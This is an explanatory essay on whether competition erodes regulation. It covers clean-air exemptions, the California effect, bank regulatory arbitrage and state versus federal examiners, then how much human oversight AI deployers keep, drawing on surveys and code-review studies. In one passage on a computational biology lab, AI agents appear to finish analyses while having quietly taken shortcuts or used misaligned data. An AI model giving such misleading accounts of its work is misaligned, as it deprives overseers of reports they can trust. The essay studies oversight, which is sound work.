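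A state law that bars an agency from exceeding federal standards matters more when those standards are loosened. *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass* (Lipton and Joselow, 2026) reports that since returning to office, President Trump has exempted 202 industrial facilities in 39 states and Puerto Rico from clean-air rules that were about to take effect. About 3.3 million people live within three miles of at least one of them. An agency bound by such a state law has little room to make up for the exemptions with stricter limits of its own.

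Competition between states doesn't explain the exemptions themselves. The chemical industry had already pleaded with federal officials, filed lawsuits and appealed to Congress, with little success until the administration changed. Its eventual success resembles the unequal influence Swire describes, though he worried mainly about state governments.

### When a strict market pulls others up

Competition can also spread strict rules. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's rules on car exhaust. Swire recounts that the Clean Air Act of 1970 specifically allowed California to set stricter car standards than the rest of the country. In 1990, Congress raised the national standards to California's level and let California go further. Four years later, twelve eastern states and the District of Columbia announced that they would adopt the new California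 standards.

In Vogel's explanation, California's market is too large for carmakers to give up, so they learn to build cleaner cars. They then have less reason to oppose California's standard elsewhere, and other governments can see that the standard can be met at a reasonable cost. Local producers may even lobby for strict standards if they can meet them more easily than outside competitors.

The size of a strict state's market affects whether a carmaker meets that state's emissions standard everywhere or only there. A hypothetical carmaker sells a million cars a year. A cleaner engine adds $100 to the cost of each car, and producing a separate dirtier version costs $80 million a year. If 30% of its customers live in the strict state, selling two versions costs $110 million a year and making every car clean costs $100 million. The company will therefore make every car clean, and it may well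 support a strict standard everywhere, because that would force its competitors to bear the same cost. If only 10% of its customers live there, selling two versions costs $90 million, so the company will keep selling the dirtier car elsewhere.

Car standards have also spread internationally. Saikawa, in *Policy Diffusion of Automobile Emission Standards*, found a race to the top that included developing countries. Saikawa also cites research finding that countries tended to adopt ISO 14001, a voluntary environmental standard, once their main export markets had. Both findings fit Vogel's explanation, since producers in a poorer country may need to meet the standards of richer customers abroad.

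Swire argues that the California effect is limited to a small part of environmental law. California can ban the sale of a dirty car because the car will pollute California's air. But it has little power to stop a factory in Nevada from polluting while making a clean product, because it would have to monitor a factory in another state, and American courts have repeatedly struck down state tariffs on goods from other states. International trade rules also forbid governments to discriminate against foreign production processes. The effect therefore doesn't reach most pollution from factories, or the destruction of forests and wetlands to make goods for export.

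Strict product rules can also fail if people can easily avoid them. Customers in a small state can shop across the border. An oil company can send a ship that doesn't meet one state's rules to a port in another. Even when strict rules spread, they aren't always worth having. Local producers may support a standard mainly because it keeps out competitors and lets them charge more. Vogel takes no general position on whether strict rules are worth having.

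Because an insurer deals directly with its policyholders, a state can require a person to review its residents' claims, even if the reviewer works somewhere else. The California effect could therefore help even though human review of an AI system's decisions is part of how a deployer produces a service. But the state has less influence over how the insurer treats customers elsewhere. A carmaker needs a second design to sell a dirtier car in other places, whereas an insurer may need only a software setting that sends claims from the strict state to a reviewer and lets the AI system settle the rest.

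## Whether governments relax financial rules to compete

A race among governments to relax their rules is more plausible in finance than in pollution, because a bank can lend in another country without building anything there, while a factory takes years to move. *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012) cites figures showing that international banks' claims on foreign borrowers grew from $1.1 trillion in 1987 to $34 trillion in 2007. The Basel agreements set some common standards, but national authorities still write and enforce most of the rules.

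Losses also spread more easily in finance. When a bank fails, it can damage banks abroad that have lent to it. A government that counts only the harm at home may therefore make its rules too lax, just as a state may regulate factories too lightly when their smoke drifts over the border. The threat that banks will leave gives the government another reason to keep its rules lax.

### Where banks send their money

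Houston and colleagues tracked the claims that banks from 26 countries held on borrowers in 120 countries between 1996 and 2007. They compared the growth of these claims with surveys of each country's banking rules, which covered the types of business a bank may enter, the capital it must hold to absorb losses, the information it must disclose and the power of its supervisors. They adjusted for other influences on lending, such as national income, distance and a shared language.

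Money tended to flow from stricter countries to laxer ones. Other things being equal, claims on the country with the fewest restrictions on banks' activities grew about 2.25 percentage points a year faster than claims on the country with the most. This is a large difference, since average growth was 2.9%. Over ten years, that gap would leave claims on the laxer country about 25% higher.

The link was much stronger when the receiving country was rich, protected property and gave creditors strong rights. A bank may want light rules for itself, but it also wants reliable courts when a borrower doesn't repay. A country with weak courts therefore can't attract much lending just by dropping its banking rules, and has less reason to try. Companies that use AI probably make a similar calculation. An insurer choosing where to process claims might want few rules on automation but also enforceable contracts.

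Houston and colleagues acknowledge that governments might instead be changing their rules in response to the money. To test this, they used factors that help to shape a country's banking rules but shouldn't affect lending directly, such as its latitude and ethnic diversity, and their results held. But latitude may also affect lending in other ways, so the test only reduces the doubt.

*Foreign Investment, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Risk of U.S. Banking Organizations* (Frame, Mihov and Sanz, 2017) covers 135 American banking groups and their 8,194 foreign subsidiaries from 1995 to 2013. American banks alone are less likely to shape another country's rules, so reverse influence, in which banks affect the rules of the countries they enter, is less of a concern. A subsidiary is a separate company that must follow the rules of the country where it operates, while a foreign branch is part of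 the bank itself and stays mainly under the rules of the bank's home country. If banks go abroad to escape rules at home, countries with lax rules should attract their subsidiaries but not their branches.

Frame and colleagues found that a banking group was 1.3 percentage points more likely to have a subsidiary in a country whose regulation was one standard deviation laxer. The average likelihood was 6.9%. Branches also seemed more common in lax countries, but the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for Britain, which has long attracted American bank branches.

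An AI deployer that moves work abroad may be in a similar position to a foreign branch. If a country requires a person to review its residents' insurance claims, that rule can still bind an insurer that processes the claims in another country, although the insurer might hope that nobody will check its foreign office.

### Escaping a costly rule or taking a hidden risk

A bank that goes abroad to avoid a rule doesn't necessarily do harm, because the rule may have been a bad one. *Regulatory arbitrage and cross-border bank acquisitions* (Karolyi and Taboada, 2013) contrasts a benign motive with a harmful one. A bank may want profitable business that excessive rules prevent at home, and it may bring better management and supervision to the foreign bank it buys. Or it may want somewhere to take large risks at taxpayers' expense.

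Karolyi and Taboada studied 916 deals between 1995 and 2012 in which a bank bought a majority stake in a bank in another country. The buyers tended to come from countries with stricter rules than the countries they bought in. Announcing a deal raised the share price of the bank being bought and the combined value of the two banks, and the gains were larger when the buyer came from a stricter country. The buyers' competitors also gained. The researchers found no sign that other banks in either country became a greater danger to the financial system.

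They conclude that the motive was mostly benign. In a later summary under the same title, Taboada adds that buyers from strict countries did not necessarily choose the countries with the weakest regulation, though banks that wanted to hide risks would be expected to do so.

Share prices are a poor guide to harm, though, because they reflect only what shareholders expect to gain. Suppose a bank with $50 million of shareholders' money buys a foreign bank whose loans have a 90% chance of earning $30 million and a 10% chance of losing $400 million. On average, the loans lose $13 million. But the shareholders can't lose more than their $50 million, so they expect to gain $22 million and the share price should rise. Depositors, deposit insurers or taxpayers would bear the rest of the loss. Karolyi and Taboada's finding about other banks addresses part of this objection, but the buyers' own risk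 matters too.

Frame and colleagues measured this kind of risk for 64 of the American groups. When a group's foreign subsidiaries were in countries with regulation one standard deviation laxer, the loss its shareholders might suffer in a bad period was 11.9% higher, and its contribution to the risk of the whole American financial system was 9.9% higher. Risk rose in the year after a group entered a country with lax regulation, and the increase was still visible four years later. The increase occurred mainly in groups with weak risk management, but these groups were less likely to have subsidiaries in such countries, which limited the damage.

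Karolyi and Taboada also cite a study by Ongena, Popov and Udell of European banks that lent in 16 Eastern European countries. Banks made riskier loans abroad when their home countries restricted their activities more tightly and required more capital, but strong supervision at home reduced the risks they took abroad. These findings make the harmful explanation more plausible, at least for some banks. A strict rule may push risk into another country if nobody at home watches what the bank does there.

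The countries that receive the money may still benefit. *Cross-Border Bank Flows and Systemic Risk* (Karolyi, Sedunov and Taboada, 2023) found that in 86 countries between 1995 and 2018, larger inflows from foreign banks went with lower risk in the receiving country's banking system. The reduction was greater when the money came from countries with stronger oversight. This is compatible with what Frame and colleagues found, because they measured risk in the banks' home country. The receiving country may gain a well-run lender while the home country is left with a riskier bank.

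*Supervisory arbitrage and real effects* (Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, 2025) helps explain why a country might want to keep its supervision light. When supervisors in two countries agree to share information or inspect banks together, a banking group finds it harder to take risks there. Beck and colleagues found that the group's subsidiaries elsewhere then made larger loans at lower interest rates, especially to sound companies and existing customers, and that the borrowers invested more and earned higher profits. They suggest that such benefits may explain why differences in supervision persist and why supervisors cooperate so little. Agreements typically cover only about a quarter of an affected group's operations.

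### How governments responded

Money moves towards lighter rules, but a race also requires governments to relax their rules to attract it. There is much less evidence that they do.

Most countries tightened their restrictions on banks' activities between 1999 and 2006, according to the surveys that Houston and colleagues used. Vietnam, Nicaragua, the Dominican Republic and Costa Rica became much stricter, while Mexico, Belgium, Oman and Romania were among the countries that eased theirs. The overall trend is the opposite of the general loosening that a race to the bottom would produce, but it doesn't prove that competition had no effect, because governments might have tightened their rules more without it.

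Countries seem to influence one another's financial rules. Frame and colleagues found that a country's rules tended to resemble the average for its region, which they interpret as "regulation contagion". Houston and colleagues point out that a policy can come to look like best practice as more countries adopt it. A race to the bottom requires countries to follow laxer neighbours more readily than stricter ones, and neither observation shows that they do.

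Company law offers another test, because moving is especially easy. An American company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and that state's law then governs the relationship between its managers and shareholders. In 1974, the legal scholar William Cary described a "race for the bottom, with Delaware in the lead". Managers choose the state, and the worry is that they may prefer one that protects them from shareholders. Ralph Winter argued in 1977 that competition should instead lead states towards the best rules. If a state's law lets managers cheat shareholders, investors will pay less for shares in companies incorporated there, which gives those companies a reason to leave.

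Winter's argument is more convincing for company law than for banking. Investors can pay less for shares in a company governed by bad law, but taxpayers who rescue a failed bank never had the chance to refuse the risk.

*The Race to the Middle* (Magnuson, 2020) points out that both sides assume states try to differ from one another. It argues that a state often has more to gain from copying a law that many others already have. The state can see how the law has worked elsewhere, and companies and their lawyers already understand it. The law also fits with those of other states, and Congress is less likely to intervene. States therefore drift towards familiar rules that are satisfactory but seldom the best. A poor rule can survive because it is common, and states have less reason to try something new.

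Magnuson's argument is a theory about incentives, not a measurement of how laws have changed, but it offers a reason why governments need not keep loosening their rules even when companies can move easily. A company that uses AI in 20 states may find it cheaper to follow 20 similar sets of rules than 19 similar sets and one that is much lighter.

Countries that agree on a common rule can still compete through how they apply it. Karolyi and Taboada describe a 2003 model by Viral Acharya in which countries harmonise their capital requirements but not their treatment of failing banks. In the model, banks take more risk in countries that let weak banks keep operating, which reduces the profits of banks in stricter countries and forces some out of business. Supervisors everywhere eventually become as lenient as the most lenient among them.

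### One bank, one set of rules, two supervisors

The best evidence of uneven oversight in finance comes from American supervisors who applied the same rules to the same banks. A bank in the United States can get its charter, or licence to operate, from the federal government or from a state. A state-chartered bank has both a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

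Simply comparing banks under different supervisors would be misleading, because a bank can choose its supervisor by choosing its charter. Risky banks may choose lenient supervisors, and those supervisors' banks would then do worse partly because they were riskier to begin with. The mortgage lender Countrywide, for instance, changed federal supervisors in 2007 after its old ones became more critical of its property appraisals and some of its loans.

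The Riegle Act of 1994, which was meant to reduce paperwork, also made it possible to compare state and federal examiners more fairly. It allowed them to take turns inspecting state-chartered banks. They alternated every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks, so a bank's condition did not determine who came next. Both used the same scale, from 1 (soundest) to 5 (most concerning), and only banks rated 1 or 2 took part in the rotation. The overall rating reflects a bank's capital, loans, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market risk. It affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it can open branches or merge.

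*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and state examiners 38%, a ratio of about 1.6, though the paper describes federal examiners as almost twice as likely to downgrade a bank. Federal examiners made 69% of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, which partly reversed the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in the ratings for management, where examiners probably have the most room for judgement.

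Banks also behaved differently depending on who had examined them last. After a federal examination, they reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned lower returns. Their lending did not grow more slowly, so the tougher examinations don't seem to have reduced the supply of credit, at least in the short run. Some of the changes began in the six months before federal examiners arrived, apparently because banks were preparing for a stricter examination. This suggests the difference between the examiners was larger than the ratings show.

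The rotation itself seems to have weakened oversight. Agarwal and colleagues compared state-chartered banks with similar federally chartered institutions, whose supervision had not changed in the same way, before and after the rotation began. Once the examiners started taking turns, the state-chartered banks received better ratings, reported fewer bad loans and held slightly less capital. Congress had made visits from the stricter examiner less frequent without lowering any standard for safe banking.

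Leniency was also associated with later trouble. The gap between federal and state ratings was about 40% wider in states where the rate of bank failures was one standard deviation higher. Individual banks whose past gap was one standard deviation wider were 40% more likely to become "problem banks". This second result is weaker evidence, because a problem bank is one that examiners have rated 4 or 5, so the study is partly using old ratings to predict new ones. The result for bank failures doesn't have this flaw. But lenient supervisors weren't assigned to states at random, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish cause and effect.

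The state supervisors' association, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS, 2012), had already objected to an earlier draft. It argued that state and federal examiners share their findings and often visit banks together, so a rating can't always be attributed to one of them. It also argued that the harsher rating isn't necessarily the correct one, since state examiners may understand local conditions better. And it complained that the draft began with the failure of Washington Mutual, a bank that federal agencies supervised.

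Coordination between the examiners doesn't easily explain the gap. If they agree on ratings together, the ratings should be similar whoever leads the visit, which would make the measured gap smaller. CSBS's argument about harsh ratings is stronger, because the figures on failures suggest that some states were too lenient overall but can't show that any particular downgrade was right.

CSBS also pointed out that the largest banks needed rescuing in the financial crisis, and that none of the largest rescued banks had ever counted as a problem bank. This suggests that federal supervisors have weaknesses of their own, perhaps especially with banks that matter to the whole national economy, but it doesn't explain why state examiners gave the smaller banks in the study better ratings.

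### Why state supervisors were more lenient

Concern for the local economy had the largest effect of the causes Agarwal and colleagues tested. The gap between federal and state ratings widened by about 50% when a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, and by about 20% when house price growth was one standard deviation lower. State supervisors were therefore most lenient when banks were most likely to be in trouble.

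A state can have reason to be lenient with a weak bank even when it isn't competing with other states. Suppose that closing the bank would cost the state $10 million in lost jobs and lending. Leaving it open would avoid that cost but add $15 million to the expected losses of the federal deposit insurance fund. If the state's own banks pay 2% of the fund, they bear only $300,000 of the extra loss, and banks in other states bear the rest. The state is better off leaving the bank open, although the country as a whole would save $5 million by closing it.

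Inadequate training also played a part. States that spent a larger share of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, gave ratings closer to the federal ones. Neither the number of examiners per bank nor the department's budget relative to the banks it supervised made a clear difference. AI deployers may likewise catch more errors by training their reviewers than by hiring more.

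The 2012 draft by Agarwal and colleagues also blamed regulatory capture, in which supervisors come to serve the industry they oversee. CSBS called this insulting and said there was no evidence for it. The later version largely supports CSBS on this point. It found no sign that corruption explained the differences between states, and examiners did not seem to go easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. States whose examiners more often moved to jobs in finance were stricter, possibly because they employed better examiners.

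The evidence on competition for charters is harder to interpret. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC charge nothing for their examinations, but state supervisors charge fees that rise with a bank's size, so a state loses income when a large bank switches to another charter. Large banks can also switch more easily, because switching costs about the same for a bank of any size. The gap in ratings was about 30% wider for banks one standard deviation larger. But large banks also employ more local people and are harder to examine, so this result fits the other explanations equally well.

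More new banks set up in states with more lenient supervisors. This is further evidence that banks respond to leniency, but it doesn't show that states became lenient to attract them. To show that, researchers would need to find states relaxing their examinations after rival states had done so, as Konisky and Woods did for mining and air pollution.

The remedy depends on the cause. If states were competing for charters, a common minimum standard for examinations might stop them, but it would do less about examiners who lack training or supervisors who fear for local jobs. Agarwal and colleagues suggest giving a more distant supervisor the power to step in early, especially in hard times and at large banks. Concern for local jobs could also weaken AI oversight if a regional authority had to decide whether to penalise a hospital or insurer that employed thousands of local people.

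## How much oversight AI deployers keep

Most deployers' checks on AI leave no public record, unlike bank examinations, which produce ratings that researchers can compare years later. The evidence for 2025 and 2026 comes mainly from surveys, in which managers describe their own companies, and from software development, where programmers' tools record who approved each change. The software records are better evidence, but they cover a field where firms suffer much of the harm from their own mistakes.

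### What managers report

Surveys give conflicting impressions of how closely companies supervise AI. Fortune (2025) and HFS Research describe companies that keep their agents under tight control. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) describes a similar result from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In other surveys, many companies let AI act alone (Pogorelec, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, 2026; Dayanand, *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?*; EconoTimes, *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*, 2026).

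| Reported by | Who answered | Sponsor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune | 603 business and technology leaders worldwide, July 2025 | Workato and Amazon Web Services | 6% fully trust agents to run core processes on their own |
| HFS Research | 545 senior executives in 11 industries | HFS Research with Genpact | Nearly 80% run agents in assisted or supervised modes, with people approving key decisions |
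| Salivio | 1,100 developers and technology professionals in 177 countries | Stack Overflow | 63% rarely or never let agents complete tasks without human intervention |
| Pogorelec | 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million | Not named, but the article quotes the head of Avanade, a technology consultancy | More than half say their AI can act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without approval |
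| EconoTimes | 202 senior AI decision-makers at US public companies with revenue of at least $1 billion | EY | 85% of those using agents run some systems without real-time human involvement |
| Dayanand | 800 senior executives | Dataiku | 72% would approve an agent's critical decisions even if they could not review the reasons |

Most of these answers could be true of the same company. Suppose staff at a retailer approve everything that nine of its ten agents do, while the tenth sorts incoming email by itself. The retailer supervises nearly all its agents, but it also runs one without real-time human involvement.

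The result from the 3,600 decision-makers covers five categories of AI, including robotic process automation, which is software that repeats fixed steps such as copying figures between forms. Companies buy such software so that nobody has to approve each step, so the 56% who say it runs without routine review may never have had a review to give up.

Most of the sponsors sell something that the results help promote. Workato and Amazon sell tools for building agents, and EY sells assurance, which includes checking companies' controls. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) reports an IBM survey in which 77% of technology executives said AI adoption had outpaced governance. It also reports that 96% of respondents to a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, said requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI project.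 Sponsors' interests affect which questions get asked and which answers reach the headline, though they don't make the figures false.

Showing that oversight has weakened requires data from more than one point in time. In Stack Overflow's survey, the share of respondents using agents at work rose from 31% to 59% in a year, and daily use rose from 14% to 37%. Even if every user stayed equally cautious, that growth would roughly double the amount of unsupervised work. Respondents' main reason for restricting agents was doubt about accuracy, which concerned 82% of them. If that doubt is why people stay involved, supervision should loosen as agents improve, whether or not deployers face competition.

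### Fewer plans to drop human approval

The clearest measurement of change suggests that companies are becoming more cautious. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports two surveys by VentureBeat, a technology news site, about changes to production, the live systems that a company and its customers rely on. In July 2026, 75% of respondents at companies with autonomous agents said they already let some changes go live based on automated tests alone, or were preparing to within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

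The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom 16% had no autonomous agents, so the 56% is based on about 118 answers and has a margin of error of nine points either way. If the July sample was about the same size, the 95% confidence interval for the drop is 7 to 31 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop, but its size is very uncertain.

A more serious problem is that the two surveys used separate groups of self-selected readers and panel members. People with the final say over AI purchases made up 44% of the July group and 53% of the August group. These buyers were more willing than other respondents to drop human review (88% in July and 61% in August), so their larger share in August should have raised that month's figure and can't explain the fall.

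Another reason for doubt is that the use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% between the same two surveys. Companies rarely take up a tool that fast, so the August group probably differed from the July group in other ways too. The question also combines what companies do with what they plan, and a company can drop a plan within a month but can hardly rebuild a review process that quickly. In August, 32% already allowed unreviewed changes for some low-risk agents or changes, and another 24% were building towards it.

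If the shift is real, it runs against the idea that competition steadily erodes oversight. Failures after release may explain it better than competition does. Among respondents whose companies test AI before release, 61% said that an agent or AI feature had passed its tests in the past year and then failed in front of customers. Competition may have made those failures more damaging, since a disappointed customer can go elsewhere, but Plumb points out that the data don't establish a cause. Spending plans barely changed. When asked which reliability investment would grow most, respondents most often chose human review, at 31% in July and 30% in August.

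### Deadlines and rivals

EY (2026) published its survey of 202 AI decision-makers in September. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) reports that 98% had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% couldn't detect unauthorised agents in their own systems, and 47% acknowledged bypassing governance at some point to meet a deployment deadline. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) gives the same figure, 47%, as the share of organisations that bypassed governance to deploy AI faster.

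A deadline isn't evidence of competition, since it may come from a rival's launch, the end of a budget year or a promise by the chief executive. Public agencies with no rivals have deadlines too. The figure also groups a company that skipped one form with one that ignores its own rules every week.

EY's *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports a January and February 2026 survey of 500 American business leaders at technology companies with at least 5,000 employees. Asked to choose, 85% said their company put speed to market first and managed risks as the technology developed, while 15% said it put "exhaustive pre-launch vetting and total regulatory alignment" first. This wording probably exaggerates the preference for speed, because few managers would describe their vetting as exhaustive or their regulatory alignment as total.

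The same executives reported that 52% of department-level AI projects ran without formal approval or oversight. Competitive haste may explain some of this, but employees also adopt convenient tools without asking anyone, which requires no pressure from a rival. In the survey that Pogorelec describes, a manager at a Canadian healthcare company admitted uploading company information to an AI app despite understanding the security implications.

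Pogorelec also reports that 87% of the 3,600 decision-makers thought AI projects needed faster authorisation "to stay competitive". Competition is given as the reason in the statement itself, so a manager who simply finds the approval process tedious can agree with it. The decision-makers seem to want quicker checks more than they want fewer of them. Of those who agreed that authorisation should be faster, 91% also wanted the company's approval and control of AI to be more effective. When respondents named their highest priorities, 45% included strong governance, access controls and responsible use, compared with 26% for deploying AI as quickly as possible.

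A company can learn even less about its rivals from their public documents. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searched 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest companies, including all of the top 100, for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Of the top 100, 96 deploy AI in their products, services or operations, and 32 acknowledged no AI risk. The researchers estimate that 62% of the top 1,000 acknowledge none. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design, but did not influence the analysis.

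None of the top 100 acknowledged "competitive dynamics" as a risk. This doesn't show that deployers feel no pressure, because the study's definition of the term, the same one used in the earlier survey of specialists, leaves deployers out. A company is also unlikely to say in its annual report that competitors are pushing it to drop checks. Of the top 100, 71 reported some measure against AI risk and 68 acknowledged at least one particular risk. They rarely gave enough detail for Saeri and colleagues to match a measure to a risk, so the documents don't show how much checking the companies do.

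### A software company that doubled its output

Records of actual reviews avoid many of these problems. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before the author merges it into the product. The company bought AI coding tools without usage limits. It gave the researchers the records of 196,212 pull requests but took no part in the analysis.

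The average active developer's output more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. On their preferred estimate, AI raised a developer's output about 1.5-fold. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, and they can't tell how much of it AI caused. Developers didn't seem to be inflating the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

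The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because volume tripled, these percentages understate how much code now goes unread. For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, about 11 had no human review. It now handles 310 in the same time, and about 99 have no human review, nine times as many as before.

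Yet the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. If each reviewer's comments stay constant while the number of reviewers grows 1.5-fold and the number of pull requests grows 3.1-fold, the share of pull requests with a comment should fall from 39% to about 19% (39% × 1.5/3.1). It actually fell to 21%, so limited human attention can explain roughly all of the decline. Reviewers handled most of the extra load by approving pull requests without comment, and the median reviewer's number of such approvals roughly doubled.

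The code did not visibly get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code base. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that these measures miss service failures, defects that emerge slowly and code that becomes hard to maintain. A reversal also depends on somebody noticing the fault, which may happen less often when fewer people read the code.

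Trust in AI-written code doesn't seem to be the main reason that review declined. Among changes by the same developer in the same month, people were about as likely to review the AI-written changes as the others, and they left about 9% more comments on the AI-written ones. Those changes also took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

Fear of faster competitors may have led the company to set its target of doubling engineers' output. But a monopolist could set the same target to get more from its payroll, and one company's records aren't enough to tell the two motives apart. He and colleagues also warn that this company was unusually keen on AI, so its gains in output are probably larger than most firms would see.

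### The same pattern in public code

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found something similar in the public AI projects of 224 organisations. They compared early 2024, before AI agents were writing code, with the nine months to June 2026. Each quarter had 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests.

People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as in 2024. The typical review rate for pull requests that did show AI use was 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. By June 2026, however, reviewers were writing only 36% as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024 on AI-assisted changes, and 46% as many on other changes.

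Meanwhile, the median regular contributor was producing 183% more code. If total code grew by the same proportion, reviewers were writing 1.0 to 1.3 times as many comments as before. As at the software company, people seem to be checking about as much as they used to, while the amount to check has nearly tripled. Accounts that submit changes in bulk, often with automated tools, had the smallest share of their pull requests reviewed. That share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to about 40% among projects that were active throughout.

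Many of these organisations compete to develop AI, yet humans still reviewed most of their pull requests. That is mildly reassuring about whether review happens, but not about how thorough it is. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors question developers about their own code and halt work that nobody understands, but they acknowledge that competing AI labs might gradually weaken such audits.

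Other research points to volume as a cause. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) draws on a survey and interviews with developers. In the survey, 39% to 46% used AI to draft review comments that a person then handled, and 13% to 23% let AI comment autonomously. The interviews suggest that teams turn to AI reviewers because they have too many pull requests, though the survey's correlations can't prove it. The volume problem persisted even with AI review.

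Each check may also take more work than before. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. The study by He and colleagues found the longer delay but no increase in rounds.

### A named reviewer and a working check

An approval without a comment could mean that the reviewer read the change carefully and found nothing wrong, or that they approved it without reading it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that putting a person into a process doesn't by itself amount to oversight. They say a reviewer needs to know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to step in before the damage is done.

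The evidence comes from a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well AI agents handled ordinary research tasks. An agent could appear to finish an analysis when it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data, and the scientists discovered this only by going back through its outputs and logs. The laboratory has no customers to lose to a faster one, so these difficulties arise without any competition. The agents' reliability doesn't solve the problem, because people find it harder to stay alert when a system is usually right. This difficulty is also behind the contracting paradox.

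Company surveys tend to measure control but not the other conditions. EconoTimes reports that EY and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 senior business and government leaders, 65% of whom said they could halt an agent or withdraw its access immediately. Only 52% used real-time oversight for most or all of their agents. Being able to stop an agent does little for a company that doesn't notice when the agent goes wrong. In EY's poll of technology companies, half the respondents said their heads of AI governance could halt an important project on their own authority, while 42% said this required the board or chief executive.

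Passi and Singh warn that reviewers without adequate means can become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they could not have prevented. This could give a deployer a reason to keep reviewers who catch very little. For example, an insurer that can tell the public that a named employee approved every decision may escape some of the blame for errors, even if that employee had ten seconds for each file. Competition might then lead deployers to keep their reviewers but give them less time to do the job, and a survey that counts reviewers would not show the change.

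Fewer human approvals don't always mean weaker safeguards. In the survey by EY and Oxford Economics, 6% of organisations had monitoring, detection and recovery in place for most or all of their agents. Of those organisations, 54% were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior approval, compared with 33% of the others. For regulatory filings, the figures were 46% and 24%. A company that can spot and reverse a bad payment within minutes has less need for someone to approve payments beforehand. But 6% is only about 105 organisations, the survey shows an association rather than a cause, and EY sells help with such controls.

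### Software firms and health insurers

A software company, like the online shop with corrupted stock records, soon suffers from most of its own mistakes. The company that doubled its output therefore has a strong reason to bring back human review if automated review misses too many faults, but less reason to look for a hidden flaw that might expose its customers' data years later.

A health insurer that uses AI to decide claims has nearly the opposite incentive, because it keeps the money when a claim is wrongly refused. Suppose an insurer's AI wrongly refuses 1,000 claims worth $2,000 each. One patient in ten appeals and wins, and each appeal costs the insurer another $500. The insurer spends $250,000 instead of the $2 million it owed. If it employed doctors to review the refusals and they caught 80% of the errors, it would spend $1.65 million, which is $1.4 million more, plus the doctors'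 pay.

An insurer has reason to have people review its AI's denials only if the law requires it, or if lawsuits, penalties, lost customers or the managers' own conscience make the review worthwhile. It has much more reason to check approvals, and it could have people review only the expensive ones while truthfully saying that they review half of its AI's decisions.

Competition could make this worse. An insurer with a million members that pays $6 billion a year in claims would save $60 million by wrongly refusing 1% of them by value, enough to cut each member's annual premium by $60. Since customers can compare premiums but not wrongful refusals, other insurers might then have to refuse more claims to match the price. Large employers that buy cover for their staff could resist this pressure by asking each insurer how many claims it refuses and how many of those refusals it reverses on appeal.

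The studies above measure software reviews much better than insurance decisions, so this comparison is based on incentives, not observed practice. It suggests that the more reassuring part of the software evidence may not apply to insurers. A software company wants to reverse harmful changes, so outsiders can learn something about the quality of its software from a steady rate of reversals. The nearest equivalent for an insurer is the number of refusals overturned on appeal, which in the example would reveal only 100 of 1,000 errors. Human review could fall as far at a health insurer as it did at the software company, and much of the resulting harm would not appear in the insurer's records.

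### Rivals, reliability or the cost of checking

Competition, more reliable AI, and the expense or tedium of checking could each reduce oversight, and each calls for a different response. If competition is the cause, a common minimum standard should help. If reviewers are overloaded, a deployer would neglect its checks even without competitors. If the AI now makes so few errors that checking is no longer worth the expense, the reduction in oversight doesn't need a remedy.

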